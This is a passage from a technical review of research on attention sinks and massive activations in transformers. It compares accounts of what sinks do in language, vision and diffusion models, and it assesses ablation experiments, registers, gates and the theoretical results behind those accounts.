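Training can also change how much a model depends on its sink. Xiao and colleagues trained three models of 160 million parameters under the same settings. Removing the starting tokens raised an ordinary model's perplexity from 18.05 to 27.87. The second model was trained with a trainable extra token at the start of every sample, and removing its starting tokens raised perplexity from 18.01 to 1,235. The third model had an extra token whose key and value were all zeros, so the token could absorb attention but supplied no signal. With only that token kept, perplexity was 19.90, and the model needed three more starting tokens to reach 18.01. This gap may not mean that the first tokens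 do more than absorb attention, because a key of zeros always produces a score of zero, which prevented heads from directing extra attention to the token when needed.

Evicting the first tokens removes both their attention weights and their value vectors. The collapse in Llama-2 therefore shows that the model depends on its sink, but not whether it depends on the sink as an outlet for attention or on a signal the sink carries.

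### Switching heads off

A model could switch off an individual head by directing its attention to the first token, provided that token's value vector is close to zero. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the BOS token.

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) found that another head, in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, has a sink on Wikipedia samples but not on GitHub code. The researchers also set the outputs of three heads to zero and measured the change in loss. Zeroing a head that was dormant on Wikipedia did not change the loss there. This is better evidence of function than a sink rate because it compares the same head with and without its sink, but it covers only three heads in one model.

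*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the test to Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. It removes one head at a time and measures the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. In the deeper layers, removing heads with a stronger sink on the BOS token affected the score less.

*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) proposes zeroing all the dormant heads together, since other heads may compensate when only one is removed. It uses value vectors and head outputs as well as attention weights to identify dormant heads, because a head can put 95% of its attention on the first token and still add a large vector to the residual stream.

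### Limiting how much tokens mix

Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks help the network as a whole avoid over-mixing, in which the tokens' vectors can become too similar after many layers of attention for the model to distinguish them. A sink with a small value vector reduces the weight on the other tokens. If a head spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens, a change in one of them reaches the output with a weight of 0.1. If a sink takes 80% of the attention and the ten tokens share the rest evenly, that weight falls to 0.02.

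To test this, Barbero and colleagues changed a word in a prompt to Gemma 7B and tracked how far the change spread through the other tokens' vectors. It spread further when they removed the BOS token. But removing BOS can damage a model in other ways. When they removed it from small models they had trained with a BOS token at the start of every input, the sink rate fell from 91% to 0.05% and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. A model this damaged might behave oddly for reasons other than over-mixing.

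Their evidence from scale avoids this problem. If sinks limit mixing, deeper models and models trained on longer texts should need more of them. In the LLaMA 3.1 family, the share of heads with a very strong sink is 46% in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. Small models also developed stronger sinks when trained on longer texts. Both trends fit the theory, although the larger LLaMA models are wider and have more heads as well as more layers.

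Models with more sinks do not necessarily make better predictions. Barbero and colleagues found that small models trained without a BOS token formed sinks in 65% of their heads and reached the same loss as models with sinks in 91%. When they also blocked attention between separate documents, the rate was 28% and the loss was 2.67. Peng and colleagues likewise found that training with a BOS token made little difference to performance on standard tests.

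Mistral-7B is harder to reconcile with the theory. Without the BOS token, it loses nearly all of its position-zero sink yet predicts text slightly better. The measurement covered only the first position, so the model's heads may have moved their attention to another sink. If they did not, a 7-billion-parameter model can predict text well without the protection that a sink is supposed to give, at least on the texts in that test.

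### A task that requires a sink

The best case for a single shared function is a mathematical one. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, studies a task modelled on heads like the apostrophe head. Each input begins with a BOS token and contains one trigger token, at a random position $j$. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far except BOS. Everywhere else it must output zero:

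$$y^{(i)} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{j-1}\displaystyle\sum_{k=2}^{j} x^{(k)} & \text{if } i = j, \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Three coordinates of each token's vector label it as BOS, trigger or ordinary. The other coordinates are zero in the BOS token and hold random content from a continuous distribution with bounded density in all other tokens. The theorem measures a model's error by its worst output at any position on any possible input.

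The main theorem concerns a single softmax attention layer. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level below which every such model satisfies

$$\alpha_{i,1} \geq 1-\varepsilon \quad \text{for all } i \neq j$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\alpha_{i,1}$ is the attention from position $i$ to the BOS token. A nearly perfect model must therefore put nearly all its attention on BOS everywhere except at the trigger.

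The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the model gives an ordinary token a substantial share of attention at a position where the output must be zero. That token's value vector must then be close to zero, or the output would not be. This would have to hold for a range of ordinary tokens, so the value matrix would erase the differences between them. But the model needs those differences at the trigger, where it has to output the average of those tokens. Only the BOS token can have a value of zero without making the average wrong, because it never enters the average.

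The constraint comes from softmax. Ran-Milo also constructs a layer with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to sum to one. This layer solves the task perfectly with no attention on BOS at non-trigger positions. In training, single-layer softmax models developed sinks and ReLU models did not.

For networks with several attention layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position that is neither BOS nor the trigger. In a trained network with four layers of four heads each, one head put almost no attention on BOS while others had strong sinks.

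If many heads in real models must output nothing until a trigger appears, the theorem explains why sinks appear in so many softmax transformers, regardless of which circuit produces them. It also predicts that penalising attention to BOS may only move the sink to another position. Wong and colleagues observed something similar in unaltered models, where the main sink weakens in the middle layers just as secondary sinks appear.

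The argument shows that the task leads to a sink, but it does not show that a sink in a trained model is there to keep a head silent. The task also requires an output of exactly zero, which is stricter than a real network needs. Later layers could learn to cancel a fixed vector, so a head could add the same vector to every token by default. The first token would still be a sink, but its value vector would be substantial.

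### Marking groups of tokens

A sink with a substantial value vector can do more than provide a default. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) argue in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* that some sinks label groups of tokens, a process they call "catch, tag, and release". The sink catches the attention of a group of tokens, and its value vector adds the same tag to each. The tokens carry this tag through the residual stream, and later heads use it to find the group.

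They illustrate this with a two-layer network that averages the numbers after a separator. Given 7, 2, a separator, 4 and 6, it should return 5. Each number $x$ enters the network as the vector $(x, -1)$, and the separator enters as $(0, -s)$ for some large $s$. The dot product of a number's vector with the separator's is $s$, so every number after the separator attends almost entirely to it. The causal mask prevents earlier numbers from doing so. The value matrix turns the separator's second coordinate into $+s$, which the attention step adds to 4 and 6. In the second layer, the last token attends equally to only the tokens with a large second coordinate and averages their first coordinates.

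This construction proves only that the mechanism can solve the task, although the abstract says that averaging necessitates the mechanism. The revised version, *Attention Sinks*, states more cautiously that the mechanism can solve the task and emerges in training.

The evidence from a real model comes mostly from Phi-3 Medium. One head in layer 3 has two sinks, and its outputs form clusters according to which sink each token attends to. These clusters are still visible in layer 17. Zhang and colleagues compressed the model by 50% with three methods. One of them, OATS, preserves the simple low-rank patterns in the weights that produce these sinks. Wanda and SparseGPT do not, and the models compressed with them lost some of the sinks. All three compressed models scored about the same on MMLU with no worked examples in the prompt. Their scores diverged as the number of examples rose to five,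 and the SparseGPT model did not improve.

This fits the idea that tags separate one example from the next. But OATS preserves low-rank patterns of every kind, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the sinks. The revised version also reports that simple classifiers can extract meaningful information from the tags, such as whether a statement is true, though this does not establish that the model uses that information.

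In their first version, Zhang and colleagues use the older accounts to explain the first token and apply tagging to sinks that appear later in the text. This division makes sense because if every later token attends to the first position, they all receive the same tag, which cannot distinguish one group from another. The first position could label a group only in a head like the one in Phi-3, where another sink takes over partway through the text.

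### Coordinate systems that differ by family

A tag that every token shares could still be useful as a reference point. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, argue that sinks work like the origin of a coordinate system and give tokens a fixed direction to orient their vectors against. They describe three kinds of reference frame: a centralised one in LLaMA models, with one reference token; a distributed one in Qwen2.5, with several weaker reference tokens; and a bidirectional one in the encoders BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, anchored at both ends of the text. Encoders have no causal mask, so every token can attend to the last one as well as the first.

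| Measurement | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads specialised in particular tokens | 120 | 7 | 77 |
| Main tokens they favor | First token | Comma | Start and end tokens |
| Mean number of reference tokens | 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Largest number of reference tokens | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Directional influence, first layer | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Directional influence, last layer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.93 |

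Directional influence is the cosine similarity between the reference token's value vector and the change in the other tokens' vectors. In Llama-3.2-3B it is very high in the first layer and then falls by about half, while in XLM-RoBERTa it rises with depth. The two models appear to use their sinks differently, but cosine similarity ignores length, so a very short value vector can score high even if it contributes almost nothing.

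The distinction between LLaMA and Qwen is less convincing. Qwen2.5-7B averages 1.23 reference tokens, too few to form much of a network. The earlier Qwen2-7B has a strong position-zero sink, so Qwen models can also have a dominant first token. Ruscio and colleagues attribute the different frames to different forms of positional encoding, but experiments by Kiya and colleagues suggest that rotary encoding is not the main cause of the sink.

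The timing of the frames raises another doubt. Ruscio and colleagues report that attention in the Pythia models departs from randomness within the first 8 training steps, and they take this as evidence that frames come before language learning. But Gu and colleagues' small models took at least 1,000 steps to form a sink at position zero, so the early structure in Pythia may not be a sink.

These measurements describe the geometry of attention, mostly on sentences of 6 to 50 tokens. They don't show what a model loses without its reference frame. To test the account, researchers could change the direction of the first token's value vector while keeping its length and the attention weights fixed. Performance should drop if other tokens rely on the original direction, and should barely change if the sink is a no-op.

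### Early heads that models cannot lose

Removing a head that attends to the first token can harm a model, so this attention doesn't always mean that the head is off. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) report at least one such case in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. They set the outputs of attention heads to zero in six instruction-tuned models to find the heads behind particular skills. They also found a few heads that affected many skills at once, which they call "universal heads". These heads appeared in all three Llama models and two of the three Qwen models, always in the first two layers.

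The table shows the change in accuracy for some of them, in percentage points. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so L0H31 is head 31 in the first layer.

| Model | Head | Mathematics | Code | Swearing and rhyming | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | L0H31 | −5.8 | −47.0 | −6.7 | −13.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | L1H29 | −81.3 | −63.4 | +0.3 | −37.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | L1H23 | −66.1 | −48.7 | −3.8 | −32.6 |
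| Qwen2.5-7B | L0H3 | −40.5 | −43.5 | +21.3 | −5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | L0H27 | −19.7 | −44.5 | +0.2 | −1.9 |

Without L1H29, Llama-3.1-8B often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on mathematics problems. On one coding test it returned the same prime-checking function regardless of the question, and on another it printed strings of backticks.

L0H31 is the head that attends overwhelmingly to the BOS token. Removing it is less destructive but still lowers performance on code by 47 points, so the head is clearly active. Bair and colleagues suggest that it may help create the sinks in later layers, but say that firm claims would need deeper analysis.

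Another possibility is that L0H31 supplies a constant. A head that attended only to BOS would add the same vector to every token. Zero ablation would remove that vector, while mean ablation would change almost nothing. Bair and colleagues used only zero ablation, so their results don't show whether the head supplies a constant or a signal that varies with the text.

Results from Peng and colleagues complicate both explanations. Removing the BOS token from Llama-3.1-8B nearly eliminated the sinks in its first two layers but raised the loss only slightly. L0H31 presumably had no sink to attend to without BOS, yet removing the token did far less harm than zeroing the head seems to do. The comparison is loose, because the removal experiment measured loss on ordinary text and the zeroing experiment measured accuracy on code, but it suggests that L0H31 matters partly for something other than its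 attention to BOS.

Not all models have such a head. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examined Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE at ten points in training and found no heads that specialised in the first token in the first two layers. Xiao and colleagues similarly found that these layers in Llama-2-7B mostly attend to recent tokens.

### Which accounts are compatible

The accounts based on excess attention, switching heads off and limiting mixing fit together. Softmax forces each head to put its attention somewhere, heads put it on the sink when their output isn't needed, and the tokens mix less as a result. The tagging and reference-frame accounts, unlike the others, require the sink's value vector to change the tokens that attend to it.

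| Account | Value vector at the sink | Effect of zeroing a head where it attends to the sink | What should make the sink stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess attention | Near zero | Small | No token that matches the query |
| Switching heads off | Near zero | Small | Text outside the head's specialty |
| Limiting mixing | Near zero | Small | More layers or longer texts |
| Tagging groups | Substantial | Later heads cannot find the group | Text with distinct segments |
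| Reference frame | Substantial, with a stable direction | Tokens lose a shared direction | The form of positional encoding |

The length of the value vector is therefore the most useful thing to measure before formally testing whether a sink is a no-op or a broadcast. Some sinks have long value vectors, and the classifier in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* relies most on these when it uses attention to sinks to predict when a model's output is false. This correlation does not show that those sinks cause the errors.

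*BOS Summary* gives more direct evidence that later layers can use information stored at the BOS token. Its method changes the token's internal vector to carry information about the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the average score by 3.60 points over the best alternative, while attention to BOS fell by only 2 percentage points. In the unmodified model, the BOS token comes before the prompt and cannot contain information about it, so the result doesn't show that the position normally plays this role.

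A single model can also contain both kinds of sink, because the first token's value vector may be close to zero in one head and long in another. Llama-3.1-8B may contain both. In its deeper layers, the heads with the strongest sinks tend to matter least on MMLU, but its first layer has a head that attends almost entirely to BOS and is essential for writing code.

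## Sinks that suppress and sinks that broadcast in vision and diffusion models

In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) devised a test to distinguish no-op sinks from broadcast sinks, and found both kinds in the same vision transformers. These models cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. Most also add a class token, CLS, whose final vector summarises the whole image. Vision transformers have no causal mask, so a sink can form at any position.

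### Telling the two kinds apart

Both hypotheses concern a head in which many tokens put at least $1-\epsilon$ of their attention on the same position $s$. The head's output $o_i$ for those tokens is close to zero under the no-op hypothesis and close to $a_{is}v_s$ under the broadcast hypothesis. Fesser and colleagues call the no-op case an "adaptive NOP" because the same head can still produce a useful output for other tokens.

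The attention weights can be identical in the two cases, but two lemmas show what else to measure. Suppose that the outputs are no longer than $\delta$ and that no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$. Then the sink's value vector must satisfy

$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}.$$

The other tokens together contribute a vector no longer than $\epsilon V_{\max}$, which is too short to cancel a long value vector at the sink, so the sink's value vector must approach zero as $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ approach zero.

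The other lemma covers a sink with a substantial value. In the output matrix, which has one row per token, row $i$ differs from $a_{is}v_s$ by at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$. Every row is therefore close to a multiple of $v_s$, so the matrix is approximately rank one.

An example with three tokens shows both results. Token 1 is the sink, and tokens 2 and 3 have the value vectors $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$.

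| Token | Attention to tokens 1, 2 and 3 | Output if the sink's value is (0, 0) | Output if the sink's value is (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | (0.2, 0) | (2.9, 3.6) |
| 2 | 0.9, 0, 0.1 | (0, 0.2) | (2.7, 3.8) |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | (0.1, 0.1) | (2.8, 3.7) |

With a sink value of zero, no output is longer than 0.2. By the first lemma, any sink value that keeps the outputs this short has length at most $(0.2 + 0.1 \times 2)/0.9 \approx 0.44$. The vector $(3, 4)$ has length 5 and makes all three outputs point in nearly the same direction. Fesser and colleagues measure this alignment with the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them. The stable rank equals 1 when every row is a multiple of one vector. Here it is 1.00 for the broadcast outputs and 1.67 for the no-op outputs.

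Adding the same vector to every token leaves the differences between them unchanged, so broadcasting does not necessarily make tokens more alike. A rank-one update is therefore not in itself a sign of over-mixing.

### Two artificial tasks

Fesser and colleagues first tested the hypotheses on small networks, where they knew what function the sink had to serve. In the no-op task, a single attention head receives 32 random vectors. It must output zero for each vector that has a positive dot product with a fixed direction, and reproduce the others. During training, one token became a sink, and the length of its value vector fell towards zero. Sinks also formed when the target was a shrunken copy of the input instead of exactly zero, so they can arise under weaker conditions than Ran-Milo's theorem assumes.

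In a variant of this task, the researchers gave the head a spare token to use as a sink. Tokens that needed no update gave it 99.3% of their attention, and the others gave it 1.2%. Its value vector was about 125 times shorter than an ordinary token's. Setting that vector to zero left the error at 0.019, but replacing it with an ordinary token's raised the error to 0.500. The attention weights were the same in both tests, so the head's output for tokens that needed no update was near zero only because the sink's value vector was so short.

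The broadcast task requires a two-layer network to pick out one token by its content and add a rotated copy of it to every token. In the network Fesser and colleagues intervened on, both layers gave over 90% of their attention to the chosen token, making it the sink. They replaced the sink's value with the corresponding value from another input. If that value carries the message, the output should switch to the other input's message. Swapping the value in the second layer reduced the error against this new target from 1.91 to 0.23, but swapping it in the first layer reduced the error only to 1.87.

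Two sinks on the same token in the same network therefore had different causal roles. Only the second layer's sink carried the message directly, but a researcher relying on zero ablation would have picked the first layer. Setting the sink's value to zero raised the error on the original task from 0.05 to 4.37 in the first layer and to 3.07 in the second.

### Both kinds in DINOv2

DINOv2 is a family of vision transformers that learn from images without labels. In its larger models, the CLS token is the main sink in the early layers, and image patches become the main sinks in the deeper ones. Sinks also form only in certain heads. In DINOv2-L, some heads have a sink on nearly 80% of images, while neighbouring heads never have one.

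For every sink they detected in DINOv2-G, the largest model, Fesser and colleagues compared the length of its value vector with that of other tokens and computed the stable rank of the head's output. The sinks fell into two clusters. In the early and middle layers, their value vectors were less than 0.2 times the usual length. In the deeper layers, their value vectors had an ordinary length, and the heads' outputs had a stable rank of about 1.

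They then altered sinks of each kind and recorded how much the patches' vectors changed in the final layer.

| Change at the sink | Effect for no-op sinks | Effect for broadcast sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Set its value to zero | Small | Large |
| Use the head's average sink value | Small | Fairly small |
| Use the sink's value from another image | Small | Fairly small |
| Use an ordinary token's value | Large | Large |
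| Block attention to it | Large | Large |

The first row confirms the classification. The next two show that a broadcast sink adds largely the same vector for every image, which the diagnostics could not reveal. These sinks act more like a constant bias than a channel for information about the image, unlike the sink in the artificial task. They would look nearly useless under mean ablation but vital under zero ablation, like unit B in the two-unit example at the start.

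The last row shows that blocking attention has a large effect on both kinds of sink. Masking a sink can therefore show that a model depends on it, but not which kind of sink it is. Evicting the first tokens from a language model's cache has the same limit. The DINOv2 experiments measure changes in internal vectors, so they do not establish how much accuracy the model would lose on a task.

### Registers and gates

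*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) proposed adding a few learned tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image. Attention can gather on them instead of on patches, and the network discards them at the end. In a version of DINOv2-G with four registers, they absorb most of the attention that would otherwise go to sinks on CLS or the patches. Most of the resulting sinks are no-op sinks and a smaller group are broadcast sinks, so registers move the sinks without removing either function.

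Setting registers to zero can overstate how much a model depends on their contents. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) compared this method with replacing registers with their average. The zeros created unfamiliar inputs whose effects grew from layer to layer. A simple classifier could identify an image's class from individual registers, but the models did not need that information for any task in the study.

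Fesser and colleagues also trained new vision transformers with and without registers. Across three training runs of each type, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, averaged 69.4% without registers and 69.3% with them. But the models with registers were clearly better at segmentation, which means labelling every pixel. Scores for the overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 0.166 to 0.187 on one dataset and from 0.438 to 0.499 on another.

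Another way to replace sinks is a gate, which multiplies a head's output by learned numbers between zero and one. A gate can suppress the head's output without a sink, but it provides no new way to send a shared vector to every token. Fesser and colleagues therefore designed a global pathway that combines all the tokens into one vector and adds the result back to each token. A penalty in training discourages attention from doing the same. The table shows one training run per design, measured after 50 passes through the data.

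| Model | No-op sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score (ADE20K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% | 0.212 |
| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% | 0.216 |
| Global pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% | 0.181 |
| All three | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% | 0.217 |

The gate appears to have multiplied broadcast sinks by about 40, and an increase appears under every counting rule that Fesser and colleagues tried. The evidence that it eliminated no-op sinks is weak. The standard model's 0.25 no-op sinks depend on a lenient rule, in which 90% of tokens must give at least half their attention to the sink. When the rule covers every token, the standard model has at most 0.02 no-op sinks per image, so the gate had almost none to remove.

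The results for the global pathway are harder to interpret because the models with the pathway, and only those, started training with a much larger scale on each layer's output. This setting could explain some of the difference in sinks and scores. Even so, the model with the fewest broadcast sinks had the worst scores, which is a reason not to treat a low sink count as a goal in itself.

### Different origins in different vision models

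Sinks in vision models also have different causes. The blog post *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* traces them in several model families. It measures sink strength by dividing the largest total attention any token receives by the median total. The models include CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match images with captions. DiT is a diffusion transformer, which generates an image by starting from random noise and refining it over many steps.

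| Model | Where the sinks form | What creates them | Peak strength | Change in the sink's vector length when attention there is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Four patches in the top-left corner | Position embeddings | 292 | −80% |
| CLIP | CLS, and some patches in the middle layers | A learned vector added only to CLS | 110 | +355% |
| SigLIP | Four patches in the bottom-left corner | Position embeddings | 353 | +12.5% |
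| DiT | No stable position | Position embeddings, with gates that damp the effect | 3.7 | +17% |

The best evidence for these origins comes from swapping or deleting vectors. In DINOv2, swapping the position embeddings of corner and centre patches moved the sink to the centre. Attention to the corner fell from 80.3 to 1.7, and attention to the centre rose from 1.0 to 79.8. In CLIP, deleting the vector added to CLS removed 99% of the attention to that token, but deleting the token's position embedding removed only 0.5%. GPT-2's sink, like DINOv2's, depends on a learned position vector.

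DINOv2's sinks also have very long residual vectors, but the post argues that this length doesn't attract the attention. Attention gathers on the corner patches from the first layers onward, before a single feed-forward step at layer 8 makes their vectors about 52 times as long. Swapping the directions of keys between sinks and other tokens transferred 99% of the attention, while swapping the keys' lengths changed it by less than 2%. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) also finds that long vectors come late in DINOv2-G, but reports a different precursor, in which the patches that later become outliers attend unusually strongly to CLS from about layer 12. The accounts may differ because the post studied a smaller DINOv2.

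Other researchers have independently noticed the SigLIP sinks. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), which describes a robot control system, reports that one of SigLIP's position embeddings has a length of 313, compared with an average of 22. Patches with such long embeddings attracted attention regardless of their content. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) describes a SigLIP head in which every patch gives about a third of its attention to one patch.

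The post attributes SigLIP's corner sinks to the lack of a CLS token, which could otherwise absorb surplus attention. This cannot be the whole explanation, because DINOv2 has a CLS token and still develops corner sinks. The post's figures also need some caution, because it gives the length of DINOv2's sink vectors relative to other tokens as 48 times in one place and 407 times in another.

The post also reports that zeroing up to eight of CLIP's patch sinks left classification accuracy between 54.0% and 54.7%, compared with 54.2% before. Its conclusion that these sinks are "completely non-functional" is too strong, because the test covered one task, and zeroing a no-op sink should change little even if the model relies on having somewhere to direct its attention.

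### Removing sinks from image generators

Stable Diffusion 3, which processes prompt words and image patches in one sequence, has much stronger sinks than DiT (Wu and Summa, 2026, *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*). In layer 12, the top sink in each head received 9.5% of the attention on average, about 400 times an even share. All but one of the 48,000 sinks that Wu and Summa classified were on text tokens, and almost none were at the first position.

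Where sinks form depends on how a model generates images. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, compared two diffusion models with Infinity-2B, which has a causal mask and predicts an image from coarse to fine. The first token was the top sink in 37.5% of the heads they analysed in Infinity-2B, but in under 0.5% of those in the diffusion models. Sinks in the diffusion models formed on text tokens, at the boundary between text and image, and in the corners of the image.

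Wu and Summa tested whether Stable Diffusion 3 needs its sinks, using 553 prompts from GenEval. They generated each image with and without the sinks, starting from the same random noise. To remove the sinks, they found the tokens that received the most attention in each head at every step and blocked attention to them.

| Tokens blocked per head | Layers | Change in match to prompt (CLIP-T) | Change in predicted preference (HPS-v2) | Visual difference (LPIPS) |
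|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | −0.0005 | +0.0003 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 6, 12 and 18 | +0.0009 | +0.0001 | 0.242 |
| 5 | 12 | +0.0011 | −0.0020 | 0.314 |

CLIP-T measures how well an image matches its prompt, and is about 0.33 for the unaltered model. Wu and Summa had decided to treat changes below 0.002 as negligible. Nearly all their results fall within that margin, although scores on prompts about counting objects rose by 0.0022. HPS-v2, a score that predicts which images people would prefer, also barely changed when they blocked one token per head. A test that used a model to answer questions about the images detected no change either, and neither did a smaller CLIP-T test on another generator, SDXL.

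The images themselves changed considerably. LPIPS measures how different two images look and is zero for identical images. In a separate test on 64 prompts, blocking the single top sink across all heads produced an average LPIPS of 0.347, compared with 0.053 for blocking a random token. The altered images often had a new layout, viewpoint or style but still showed what the prompt asked for.

These results support only the conclusion that the model can match a prompt without its strongest sinks in a few layers. Prompts usually don't specify composition, so CLIP-T would not register a change in layout. CLIP-T may also miss damage. When Wu and Summa blocked 50 tokens, it still showed no significant change, but HPS-v2 fell by 0.020 more than when they blocked random tokens. They acknowledge that human ratings and tests of finer details, such as the relations between objects, could reveal effects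 that their measures did not.

They also blocked sinks in at most three layers, so the other layers could compensate. Attention can even move to a different sink within the same layer, as *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found in models that answer questions about images. Removing a sink on an image token moved its attention to the sink on the text, and the answers stayed nearly the same. This shows that one sink can replace another, but the model might still fail without any sinks.

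A head can also matter more than the token it attends to. Li, Yang and colleagues found that disturbing the heads with the strongest sinks changed the images' scores more than disturbing other heads. They also found that some changes at the diffusion models' sink positions had little effect.

### Diffusion language models

Some language models also work by diffusion. They start with a row of blank tokens and fill them in over many steps, and each token can attend to those on both sides. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues, 2025) studied three of these models and found that their sinks often move during generation. In LLaDA-8B, sinks tend to form on punctuation, spaces and end-of-text tokens. In Dream-7B they usually drift from right to left, and in MMaDA-8B they mostly stay in place. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (Myrzakhan,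 Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the variance in the sink's position during generation was orders of magnitude larger in LLaDA and Dream than in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which generate text from left to right.

Rulli and colleagues then blocked attention to the top 1, 5 or 10 sinks in every head. The table shows the share of school math problems each model solved.

| Model | Unaltered | 1 sink blocked | 5 sinks blocked | 10 sinks blocked |
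|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| LLaDA-8B | 76% | 75% | 73% | 55% |
| MMaDA-8B | 54% | 53% | 54% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

The diffusion models differ sharply from Llama, and the difference was just as clear on a programming test. Rulli and colleagues say that blocking one sink lowers the diffusion models' performance by less than 1%, but Dream loses three points. With ten sinks blocked, LLaDA loses 21 points and MMaDA loses 17.

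The method may exaggerate the contrast. The researchers used attention at the previous step to choose which tokens to block, so they would have missed any sink that had just moved. MMaDA's results reduce this concern, because its sinks rarely move and it still tolerated the loss of five. Rulli and colleagues suggest that diffusion models are robust because they fill in the tokens they are most confident about first. Blocking a sink would lower the model's confidence in the tokens that rely on it, so the model would fill those in later. They did not test this explanation, but forcing a model to fill in its tokens in a random order would test it.

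Because the sinks move, Myrzakhan and colleagues gave sink tokens less influence over which weights to delete when compressing a diffusion model. The gain in LLaDA's average score on eight tests was less than one percentage point at every level of compression, and in some cases the change made no difference. The gain is too small to show that the sinks are unimportant.

Value vectors give a better indication of what these sinks do. In *One Token Is Enough*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that the average length of a sink's value vector was 2.36 in LLaDA, compared with 7.60 for other tokens, and 3.15 in Dream, compared with 7.79. They interpret the short vectors as protection against over-mixing. However, the ratios are about 0.31 and 0.40, which fall between the cutoffs that Fesser and colleagues used when counting sinks, which were at most 0.2 for a no-op sink and at least 0.5 for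 a broadcast sink. The averages could hide a mixture of both kinds, and sorting the sinks head by head would show whether they do.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues also trained diffusion models with an extra token that could attend only to itself, but all the other tokens could attend to it. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, this raised a 0.5-billion-parameter model's score from 35.2% to 48.9%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved only from 59.5% to 61.3%, and a few other scores fell. Placing the token at the end of the text worked about as well as placing it at the start. Diffusion language models can therefore benefit from training with a fixed sink, even though removing one of their moving sinks during generation does little harm.

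## Massive activations: how they arise and what removing them does

In most language models, the tokens that become attention sinks also carry massive activations. An early feed-forward step produces these activations in a similar way in several model families, but setting a handful of them to zero makes some models useless and barely changes the accuracy of others.

### Where massive activations appear

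Sun and colleagues call an activation massive if its value is above 100 and about 1,000 times the layer's median. These cutoffs suit large models. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) notes that smaller models show the same pattern at lower values, so it studies whichever coordinate is largest at the sink token.

The tokens that carry massive activations differ between models. In LLaMA-2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, only the first token carries them. In LLaMA-2-7B, the first full stop or line break does too. In Mistral-7B, Phi-2 and several other models, they also appear on further punctuation and on words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of". *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) also reports them on words such as "cold" and "polished" in Falcon-7B and two Gemma 3 models, so they are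 not limited to tokens with little meaning.

### From the early layers to the last

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) tracks the three largest coordinates through LLaMA and Qwen models. Their values start at an ordinary size, jump in an early layer, stay level through the middle layers and fall back near the end. One or two "step-up" blocks cause the jump, where a block is a single attention or feed-forward step. The middle blocks add amounts that are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the residual stream carries the values forward almost unchanged. Near the end, "step-down" blocks cancel the values by adding others of about the same size with the opposite sign.

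| Model | Layers | Steps that write the values | Steps that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 32 | Feed-forward, layer 2 | Feed-forward, layer 31 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 40 | Feed-forward, layer 4 | Feed-forward, layer 39; attention, layer 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | Feed-forward, layers 4 and 5 | Feed-forward, layer 27; attention, layer 28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | Feed-forward, layer 5 | Feed-forward, layers 45 to 47; attention, layer 48 |
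| Qwen3-8B | 36 | Feed-forward, layer 7 | Feed-forward, layers 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | Feed-forward, layer 7 | Attention, layer 40 |

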